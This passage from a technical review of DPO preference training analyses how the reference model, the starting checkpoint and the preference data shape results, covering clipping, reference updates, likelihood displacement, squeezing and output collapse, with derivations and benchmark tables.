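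The simplest change is to ignore the reference where it is wrong. Yuan and colleagues' method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces the reference gap in the loss with zero whenever it is negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\text{trained gap} - \max(0,\ \text{reference gap})\big]\Big)$$

With beta at 0.1, a pair that the checkpoint ranks wrongly by 20 starts with a marginal gradient of −0.088 under the modified loss, compared with −0.05 in ordinary DPO. When the ranking becomes correct, the gradient is still −0.05 under the modified loss, compared with −0.012 in ordinary DPO. For a pair ranked wrongly by 50, the frozen-Jacobian approximation implies that the modified loss corrects the ranking about 25 times sooner. Pairs that the checkpoint ranks correctly keep the ordinary DPO loss.

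With the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint and settings, clipping raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%. Answers from the model trained with clipping beat DPO's in 56% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The full method scored much higher on benchmarks, but it also used a stronger reference model, which Yuan and colleagues had already trained on preferences, and required an extra margin of 10 on every pair. Its average over four AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3 was 41.0%, compared with about 36.8% for clipping alone and 32.1% for ordinary DPO, so clipping accounts for a little over half of the gain.

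Clipping relies on correct labels. If an annotator chose the worse response and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, the gradient on that pair weakens under ordinary DPO, while clipping keeps pushing the model towards the mistake. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) instead update the reference during training. The "hard" version of their method, TR-DPO, copies the trained model into the reference every $\tau$ steps. Each copy resets all margins to zero, which returns the gradient with respect to each margin to its starting value. If a pair with a gap of −50 gained 10 between copies, its gradient would never fall below 54% of that value, whereas with a fixed reference it would fall to about 1% by the time the gap closed.

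The "soft" version mixes the two sets of weights after every step:

$$\text{reference weights} \leftarrow \alpha \times \text{trained weights} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{reference weights}$$

The starting checkpoint's share of the reference is $(1-\alpha)^n$ after $n$ steps. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, one of the values that worked best on smaller models, it drops to about 1% after five steps. From then on, the checkpoint affects the run almost entirely through the initial weights. Margins also stay small, so the loss has nearly the same gradient with respect to the margin for every pair, whether the ranking is right or wrong. Unlike clipping, updating the reference therefore doesn't favour wrongly ranked pairs.

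Gorbatovski and colleagues designed the method to stop quality from declining as the model moves away from its SFT version, not specifically to correct rankings. For an SFT version of Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones, against 18.2% for DPO. They took the DPO figure from another paper with the same set-up. Yuan and colleagues ran both methods themselves and found an improvement from 24.3% to 31.8%.

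The results on Pythia models were less consistent. In dialogue, soft updates beat DPO at 2.8 billion parameters, winning 42% of comparisons and losing 32%, but at 6.9 billion they won 35% and lost 41%. A test with the smallest Pythia model suggests that the updates help more than a weaker penalty would. When Gorbatovski and colleagues varied beta, ordinary DPO began to get worse at large KL divergences from the SFT model, while the versions with updates still scored well at similar divergences.

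### Stronger references and no reference

A developer can also start from the SFT checkpoint but use a better model as the fixed reference, so the margins no longer start at zero. If the starting model's gap on a pair is −10 and the reference's is +10, the margin starts at −20, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.088 at a beta of 0.1. The model ranks the pair correctly once the loss falls below 1.31, which is well above the usual starting loss of 0.693.

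Using a reference other than the starting model changes which pairs the model learns from most. A pair gets more weight if the new reference separates its responses better than the starting model does, and less if it separates them worse. Pre-DPO, which Pan and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a guiding reference in this way, and Yuan and colleagues describe its effect as an implicit reweighting of the training pairs.

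Liu and colleagues tried two more capable models as references and found that they helped only when they were similar to the model being trained, for instance in architecture or pretraining data, though they did not need to share its tokeniser. Similarity may matter because unrelated models can give very different log-probabilities to the same long responses for reasons of style, which would add noise to the margin.

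Better references also rank some pairs wrongly. Yuan and colleagues found that a Llama-3-8B model trained with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference, still ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback training pairs wrongly. They treat this as the limit of what a better reference can achieve. But SimPO optimises log-probabilities per token and they measured total log-probabilities, so some of these errors may be due to response length.

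Removing the reference sets the reference gap to zero on every pair, which is equivalent to using a reference that gives all responses the same probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the objective then becomes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for keeping its outputs varied instead of for staying close to a particular model. Without the reference, the model ranks any pair correctly once the loss on that pair falls below 0.693.

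Methods without a reference model usually stabilise training in another way. SLiC-HF and RRHF, two early examples described in the DPO survey by Liu and colleagues, add an SFT term that raises the probability of a good response. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) divides each response's log-probability by its length and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

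Yuan and colleagues compared these approaches from four starting models. Two were pretrained models that they fine-tuned on UltraChat, and the other two were the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | HyPO, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraChat SFT | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
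| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraChat SFT | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |

SimPO beat DPO in all four rows, but it differs from DPO in more than the missing reference. In a more controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues removed the reference and kept the rest of the DPO loss. They also tried replacing the reference with the model's probability for the response without its prompt. Neither version beat DPO with a well-chosen beta. With a well-chosen beta, DPO also beat ORPO, another method without a reference, reversing the reported result. SimPO's advantage may therefore come more from how it handles length and from its required margin than from the missing reference.

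### Initial weights or reference?

All of these methods change the reference but keep the same initial weights, and win rates change by up to about 10 percentage points, so the reference clearly matters. Comparing its effect with that of the initial weights would require two checkpoints of the same model and training runs for all four combinations of starting point and reference. None of these studies reports such an experiment, but SimPO offers a partial substitute because it uses the starting checkpoint only for the initial weights.

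With SimPO, the instruction-tuned checkpoints finished ahead of the UltraChat ones by 11 points for Mistral and 15 for Llama. With DPO, which also uses the starting checkpoint as the reference, the differences were 13 and 17 points. The better checkpoint therefore kept nearly all of its advantage when it wasn't the reference. Most of that advantage probably existed before preference training, since Gorbatovski and colleagues list win rates of 8.5% and 24.9% for the two types of Llama starting checkpoint, a difference of 16 points.

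This comparison suggests that the initial weights account for most of the difference between these starting models. It doesn't show how much SFT contributes, since the developers' own versions had received much more post-training than a single round on UltraChat.

About 40% of Yuan and colleagues' evaluation pairs remained in the wrong order after training with clipping, even though clipping gives wrongly ranked pairs a strong gradient for as long as they stay wrong. A fading gradient therefore only partly explains why DPO corrects so few rankings. Other causes could be how far the initial weights are from weights that rank the pairs correctly, the short training run, or the difficulty of generalising to new pairs.

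### Ranking and generated text

A model that ranks more pairs correctly doesn't necessarily write better answers. Liu and colleagues varied beta and measured ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Beta | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Mistral: win rate | Tulu: ranking accuracy | Tulu: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 7.6% | 43.9% | 8.5% |
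| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.0% | 46.2% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.3% | 48.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.1% | 53.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.4% | 68.0% | degenerate output |

High ranking accuracy was neither necessary nor sufficient for better answers. At a beta of 0.1, Mistral's win rate nearly doubled although the model still ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. At a beta of 0.005, Tulu had its highest ranking accuracy but could no longer produce usable text.

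Chen and colleagues found the same turning point within a single run. As Pythia-2.8B moved away from its starting weights, ranking accuracy and win rate against the reference at first rose together. Later, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still decreasing.

Chen and colleagues also trained models with the reference gap multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2, where 0 removes the reference and 1 gives ordinary DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when the factor was 1.25 or more. With smaller factors, models could move further from their starting weights, and those that moved furthest ranked pairs more accurately but had lower win rates. They suggest that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability a model acquired in pretraining.

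Training can correct the ranking of a pair without making the model likely to generate the chosen response. Suppose the chosen response starts at a probability of $e^{-110}$ and the rejected one at $e^{-100}$. If training lowers the first to $e^{-115}$ and the second to $e^{-130}$, the ranking is now correct, but the model will practically never generate either response. Its answers come from the many responses outside the pair, which the ranking does not measure. When the two responses are very short, such as "yes" and "no", they may together have nearly all the probability. Correcting the ranking then changes the answer that the model gives most often.

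## Where the probability goes during training

The preference data contains only a tiny fraction of the responses a model can write, so the effect of DPO depends largely on how training changes the probabilities of all the others. The loss does not determine those probabilities, since many models that differ in them can reach the same loss. The starting checkpoint strongly influences them, because its weights determine how an update on a preferred and a rejected response affects other responses.

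### One step of DPO

Write $g_y$ for the gradient of $\log P_y$ with respect to the weights, where $P_y$ is the model's probability for response $y$. One step of gradient descent on a single pair, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = s\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad s = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

To first order, a response's log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this update:

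$$\Delta \log P_y \approx s\,(g_y \cdot g_w - g_y \cdot g_l)$$

A response becomes more likely if its gradient has a larger dot product with the chosen response's gradient than with the rejected one's. The chosen response's own log-probability changes by $s(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l)$, as given earlier, so it falls when $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The dot product is then 1.2, so the chosen log-probability changes by $-0.2s$ and the rejected one by $-2.8s$.

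The chosen response's probability can fall only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$, because the dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Gradients tend to be longer for long responses and for responses whose tokens have low probability under the model. SFT on the chosen responses should therefore shorten $g_w$, which makes a fall more likely unless SFT also shortens $g_l$.

In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive the same formulas for raw probabilities, which multiply each change by $P_y$. They also tracked $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$ while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. This difference began positive and later turned negative, and the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell. The first step's direction therefore doesn't determine the direction of the whole run.

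### What is guaranteed to grow

For a small enough step on one pair, the margin grows by $s\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. In a corollary, Jian and colleagues make the stronger claim that the chosen response always improves relative to the rejected one in raw probability. A model with one weight and three responses is a counterexample, and the table gives its changes per unit of $s$.

| Response | Probability | Gradient | Change in log-probability | Change in raw probability |
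|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Rejected | 0.1 | 2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Other | 0.4 | −1.75 | +1.75 | +0.7 |

The margin grows, but the chosen response loses more raw probability than the rejected one. The gradients are consistent with probabilities that sum to one, because their probability-weighted average is zero. A log-linear model with the three gradients as its features has exactly these gradients when its weight is zero. If training continues until the margin reaches 1, the probabilities are about 0.07 for the chosen response, 0.005 for the rejected one and 0.92 for the third, which was never compared with another response. With beta at 0.1, the loss has then fallen from 0.693 to 0.644.

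The proof mistakenly reverses an inequality. It replaces $P_w + P_l$ with the smaller quantity $2\sqrt{P_w P_l}$ in a term that multiplies $-g_w \cdot g_l$. This gives a valid lower bound only if the dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, but the probability of the chosen response falls only when the dot product is positive.

Jian and colleagues use the corollary to argue that the rejected response's probability must fall whenever the chosen response's does. This holds even without the corollary, because if the chosen response's probability falls, $g_l$ is the longer of the two gradients, so $\|g_l\|^2$ exceeds their dot product.

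### A wrong answer that the checkpoint already favours

In a small experiment in the same paper, Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the product of 11 and 12 and sampled 500 responses. They used the five most likely correct responses as chosen and five incorrect responses as rejected. They left the model's most likely response, which was wrong, out of the preference pairs. During DPO, the average log-probability of the chosen responses rose and that of the rejected responses fell, as intended. The log-probability of the omitted response also rose.

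The formula for $\Delta \log P_y$ offers a plausible reason. A wrong answer to a multiplication problem can share most of its wording with the correct ones, so its gradient may overlap strongly with theirs. Jian and colleagues instead give a theorem in which the probability lost by the pair flows mainly to the most likely response. But their proof assumes that all remaining responses have almost no probability and hardly change, so the lost probability can only go to the most likely response. This assumption may be reasonable for short arithmetic answers, but in open-ended writing, a very large number of responses with tiny probabilities can together make up most of the total probability.

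The experiment used one question and one checkpoint. It shows that the probability of a model's most likely mistake can increase during DPO, but testing the checkpoint's influence would require a second version of the model with a different most likely mistake.

To stop such errors from growing, Jian and colleagues propose stable preference optimisation (SPO), which trains the model on good examples and preference pairs together. The method is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. The outer problem minimises the DPO loss plus a penalty. The inner problem finds the lowest SFT loss achievable with the current LoRA adapters, and the penalty applies to any SFT loss above that value. In practice, they estimate the lowest value with a single SFT step on the main weights.

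The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.3% | 44.3% | 35.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.1% | 50.5% | 49.6% | 54.4% |

DPO undid all of the Qwen model's gain from SFT, while SPO added to it. The comparison is not quite even, because SPO used a higher learning rate ($10^{-5}$, against $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for DPO) and continued to train on the SFT examples.

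SPO also penalises pairs for which $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$. Keeping $g_w$ at least as long as $g_l$ guarantees that the chosen response doesn't become less likely, but guarantees nothing about the rejected one. Jian and colleagues incorrectly describe the penalty as a safeguard against rejected responses becoming more likely. Accuracy on GSM8K depended little on the penalty's strength, so most of the benefit probably came from the SFT part.

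### Adding a likelihood term

A simpler remedy for a falling chosen response is to add $-\lambda \log P_w$ to the DPO loss, which is an SFT loss on the chosen response with weight $\lambda$. On a single pair, the chosen log-probability then changes by

$$\Delta \log P_w \approx s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big) + \eta\lambda\,\|g_w\|^2$$

If $g_w \cdot g_l$ is three times $\|g_w\|^2$ and beta is 0.1, the chosen response's probability rises at the first step when $\lambda$ is above 0.1. But the added term also changes the margin by $\eta\lambda(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l)$, which is negative exactly when DPO alone would lower the chosen response's probability. In the one-weight example, any $\lambda$ large enough to raise that probability shrinks the margin. A large network has more freedom to increase both the probability and the margin, but the two aims still compete.

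Jian and colleagues added a likelihood term to DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The term helped modestly on GSM8K but gave no consistent benefit on UltraFeedback, and SPO did better on both.

### Likelihood displacement and similar responses

*Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The paper calls this benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

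Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, training on many examples at once or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by running DPO on a single prompt in each run, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Before DPO, they trained each model on the preferred tokens for one pass of SFT. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

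| Model | Chosen / rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
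| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When a tabular model is trained on a single pair, the chosen response always gains probability, so displacement, in which that probability falls, cannot occur. Razin and colleagues got similar results from base models that had not gone through SFT, so SFT isn't necessary for displacement. The size of the fall varied greatly between models. With the same two answers, "No" and "Never", the chosen token's probability fell by 0.84 in OLMo-1B and 0.21 in Gemma-2B. But these models differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one feature of the starting checkpoint.

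"Yes" can become more probable when a model learns to prefer "No" to "Never" because of how networks compute probabilities. The last layer turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token has its own vector, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the dot product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. This also raises the logit of every other token whose vector points in that direction.

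Suppose the unembedding vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes", with "Never" as the stronger negative. "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), which points towards "Yes". If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", moving the hidden embedding by two units of (1, −1) changes them to about 0.135, 0.0001 and 0.865. The log-probability margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 4, but the model now answers "Yes". Real training also adjusts the unembedding vectors, which raises the chosen token's logit, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

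For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. If $a$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the chosen response, and $b$ is the same sum for the rejected one, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = a \cdot b - \|a\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for a fall, $g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_w\|^2 > 0$, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It is an approximation because it sets a coefficient for each pair of positions to one. A developer can compute it with a single pass over the data before training. Its value depends on the checkpoint, so the same preference pair can be harmless for one model and harmful for another.

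To test whether CHES scores predict displacement, Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback by score and trained models on five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. Each step up in score brought more displacement, and in the lowest-scoring subsets the chosen responses became more likely. The edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted little of the displacement.

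Some of the score's success may come from response length. Hidden embeddings from different responses nearly always have positive dot products (over 99% of them for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response raises the score. This is consistent with the gradients, which also tend to be larger for longer responses. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score in their safety experiment.

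### When safety training removes refusals

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to raise the refusal rates of two models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, with a reward model breaking ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training.

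The starting checkpoints already refused most of the time, which contributed to the failure. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a very similar one, and probability moved to compliant responses. A checkpoint that refused about half the time would have produced more pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, which generally had lower scores. When Razin and colleagues trained on each group alone, pairs of two non-refusals caused the same problem as pairs of two refusals.

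Adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusals further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Training on human-labelled responses from other models also avoided displacement. None of these methods changes the starting weights, so a checkpoint at risk of displacement can still be a usable starting point if the pairs it is trained on are distinct enough.

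### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace a related failure to lowering the probability of rejected responses. In what they call the squeezing effect, lowering the probability of an unlikely response can also lower that of nearly every other response, and move the probability to whichever one was already the most likely.

The softmax alone can produce this. Suppose a step only pushes down a rejected response with probability $P_l$, with no push on a chosen one. By the softmax gradient described earlier, this raises each other logit in proportion to that response's probability. After renormalisation, the log-probability of another response $i$ changes by

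$$\Delta \log P_i \approx s\,\Big(P_i + P_l - \sum_j P_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares measures how peaked the distribution is. It is close to 1 when one response dominates and close to zero when the probability is widely spread. A response gains only if its probability is above the sum of squares minus $P_l$. The table applies the formula to four responses and gives the changes in log-probability per unit of $s$.

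| Starting probability | Push down the 0.01 response | Push down the 0.20 response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.17 | +0.36 |
| 0.20 | −0.33 | −1.14 |
| 0.09 | −0.44 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | −1.52 | −0.33 |

In both cases only the favourite gains. If all four responses start at 0.25, pushing one down raises each of the others by 0.25, so a flat start produces no squeezing. With the peaked start, the response at 0.09 falls further when the rejected response is unlikely, by 0.44 instead of 0.25. Ren and Sutherland expect the favourite to gain more in that case too, but here it gains less. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise attributes squeezing in models that handle images to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones.

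DPO pushes the chosen response up while pushing the rejected response down. In a tabular model, and at the first token where the two responses differ, this cancels the squeezing effect because the shared terms in their logit gradients cancel. Each later token of the rejected response receives only a downward push, so squeezing can occur there and spread through shared weights. Ren and Sutherland note that these interactions make the effect more complicated in practice than in their simple case.

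Luo and colleagues argue that squeezing occurs because the push against rejected responses makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. They propose sharpness-aware minimisation as a remedy, which computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights where the loss is higher. This changes the optimiser but not the starting checkpoint.

### Measuring the squeeze and changing the start

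Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from the Anthropic data or UltraFeedback. At intervals, they measured the log-probability of many kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts, including paraphrases, answers to other questions and random sentences. Almost every kind became less likely during DPO. Paraphrases of the chosen response fell faster than the chosen response itself, which DPO directly pushes up, but more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one.

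To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland fed the model the chosen response one token at a time and recorded the probability of the most likely next token at each position. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. The tokens don't necessarily form a sensible response together, so the sum measures how peaked the model's predictions became, not how likely any one response was. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same concentration of probability makes models repeat phrases. They also report that the chosen response's probability falls more when the model has had more SFT before DPO, which is consistent with a peaked starting distribution contributing to the decline.

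Their remedy changes the starting checkpoint. They ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely, and then applied the same DPO procedure as before. During DPO, the probability of the other responses fell more slowly and the favourite tokens gained less. The table shows how often ChatGPT and Claude 3 preferred the resulting model to one whose SFT had used only chosen responses. Both of the compared models had two passes of SFT.

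| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The new checkpoint was slightly worse before DPO but better afterwards, so a checkpoint's quality before DPO does not reliably predict its quality after it. This is some of the more direct evidence that the starting checkpoint matters, because the preference data and the DPO procedure stayed the same. If each run used its own SFT model as the reference, as is usual, the experiment changed the reference as well as the initial weights. The extra SFT also used twice as many responses, although the result before DPO suggests that this alone did not help.

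### Gating the rejected response

Mouiche and Bahi (2026) later found less benefit from changing the starting checkpoint this way. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, they trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from the Anthropic data and measured how average log-probabilities changed relative to the SFT model.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
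| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses did not stop the chosen ones from falling in probability, and Mouiche and Bahi conclude that a better initialisation is not enough. But unrelated responses fell less, by 20 instead of 28, which agrees with Ren and Sutherland's finding that other responses decline more slowly. The two papers disagree more about whether this improvement is large enough than about the measurements.

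Mouiche and Bahi's own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against a rejected response once it has become very unlikely. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio in the loss by a gate

$$a = \sigma\big(50\,(\bar p - 0.10)\big)$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is about 0.99 when $\bar p$ is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1 and 0.08 when it is 0.05. Training treats the gate as a constant at each step, so the update becomes proportional to $g_w - a\,g_l$. The chosen response now falls only if $a\,g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which becomes harder as the gate closes. Because the gated margin is smaller, the gradient on the chosen response also takes longer to fade.

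Gate-DPO reached a smaller margin than DPO, so some of its advantage could come from changing the model less. However, IPO reached the same margin as Gate-DPO and still lowered the probability of both the chosen and the unrelated responses more. Cal-DPO, which pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, came close to Gate-DPO's results without a gate. A gate may therefore be only one of several ways to stop DPO from lowering the probability of rejected responses indefinitely.

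### A shift shared by all responses

Preference training can also move probability to a token to which the checkpoint gave almost none. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) compared the final hidden embeddings of models before and after preference training and found that much of the change was a single vector, nearly the same at every position, for every prompt and for both chosen and rejected responses. They call it the common-mode offset. In four runs, it lowered the log-probabilities of both responses by 15 to 65 per token while changing the gap between them by less than 3. A loss that compares responses therefore does little to prevent it.

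The offset matters when it points towards some token's unembedding vector, because it then raises that token's logit everywhere. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving. The trained model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but it answered almost every prompt by repeating the meaningless token "textt". Adding the learned offset to the untrained model's hidden embeddings caused the same repetition, while adding random vectors of the same length did not.

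This differs from squeezing, in which the model's most probable tokens gain further probability. The tokens that came to dominate here typically started 17 to 39 units of log-probability below the most probable ones. The starting model still influenced which token became dominant. Of 17 base models trained on the same lists, 14 collapsed, and they settled on different tokens. For example, Mistral 7B repeated a string of asterisks and slashes, while Gemma-2-9B produced forms of the word "crash". The models differ in their tokenisers as well as their weights, so the weights may not explain all of the variation.

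Most of these runs used a loss that averaged log-probabilities per token and had no reference model, rather than DPO. Ordinary DPO also produced an offset, but no single token came to dominate, even with three times the usual training. Li and colleagues attribute this to how soon the loss stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Because DPO scores whole responses, it stops at a small gap per token, whereas the per-token loss continues until the gap is much larger. The reference model does not seem to explain why DPO avoids the collapse, since adding one to the per-token loss did not prevent it.

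SimPO, which also has no reference model, caused collapse in Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 when Li and colleagues started from the base models and trained all the weights for three times the usual budget. With a public SFT checkpoint and SimPO's official settings, the offset grew but no token became dominant. The two set-ups differed in more than the starting checkpoint, so this is only weak evidence that SFT gives some protection against collapse.

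Adding a likelihood term on the chosen response did not prevent the collapse. Subtracting the average offset from the hidden embeddings when computing the rejected responses' part of the loss did prevent it on Llama-2. Training could then no longer lower those responses' scores by increasing the offset. Combined with a penalty on the offset, this method prevented collapse in all four base models that Li and colleagues tested, at up to three times the usual amount of training.

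## The match between the checkpoint and the preference data

Preference pairs are on-policy when the developer samples them from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from people or other models. The same dataset can therefore be on-policy for one checkpoint and off-policy for another. A dataset sampled from the starting checkpoint also becomes less on-policy during training, because its responses become less typical of the model as the weights change.

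Suppose every pair in a preference dataset compares two short, plain answers. One checkpoint usually writes such answers, while another nearly always writes long ones with headings and lists. DPO can teach both checkpoints to rank the short answers correctly. This ranking covers most of what the first checkpoint writes. But the second checkpoint's long answers don't appear in the dataset, so it can reach the same low loss without learning which of them are better.

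### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure this kind of match by coverage. If the responses in the data come from a distribution $\mu$, the data cover a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ when

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

For example, a response that $\pi$ gives half the time and $\mu$ gives one time in a thousand has a ratio of 500. Global coverage requires the inequality to hold for every policy, including one that always gives the response least likely under $\mu$. The analysis assumes that the data come from the reference model, so in an ordinary run the starting checkpoint determines the coverage.

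Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, a policy can fit the rewards well on the data and still fail completely. In their counterexample, a prompt has three responses and the reference model gives the third zero probability, so the data never contain it. Let $\pi^*$ be the RLHF optimum, with the true rewards $r^*$ shifted so that its normalising constant is 1. Now take a policy whose implicit rewards for the first two responses are both too low by a small amount $h$:

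$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)} = r^*(y_i) - h \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \pi(y_i) = \pi^*(y_i)\, e^{-h/\beta}, \qquad i = 1, 2$$

The optimum gives these two responses all the probability, so here they have only $e^{-h/\beta}$ between them, and the third response has the rest:

$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-h/\beta}$$

With beta at 0.1, an error of 0.01 puts 9.5% of the probability on the third response, and an error of 0.05 puts 39% there. The KL divergence from the reference is infinite in both cases, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

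The error $h$ cancels from the margin, so this policy has the same DPO loss as the optimum. The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. A tabular model that started from the reference would keep the third response at zero probability. A neural network gives every response some probability, and shared weights can raise it, so the practical danger is a large but finite divergence.

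Global coverage is also sufficient. The RLHF objective then falls short of its optimum by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit rewards on the data. Language models formally satisfy global coverage, but if the least likely response has a probability of $e^{-100}$, $C$ is at least $10^{43}$ and the bound is too loose to be useful.

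RLHF needs less coverage because it applies the KL penalty to responses the model generates. If the learned rewards stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the RLHF solution from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance. Even within that distance, the probability ratio for a rare response can be very large.

Song and colleagues add the same protection to DPO, with a KL penalty estimated from the current model's own responses, which need no preference labels. They call the method HyPO, but it is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' clipping method of the same name. In summarising Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate of Pythia-2.8B from 44.4% to 50.5% compared with DPO, and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. Both methods used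 the same labelled pairs, so the gain came from the additional penalty.

Shared weights can also help with responses that the data don't cover. In another example from Song and colleagues, a log-linear model has three responses with the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the data compare only the second and third responses and prefer the second, DPO raises the first weight and lowers the second. If the responses start out equally likely, moving the weights to 2 and −2 changes their probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The chosen response becomes less likely because the first response gains probability, which helps if the first response is the best of the three and does harm if it is the worst.

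### How often a response appears

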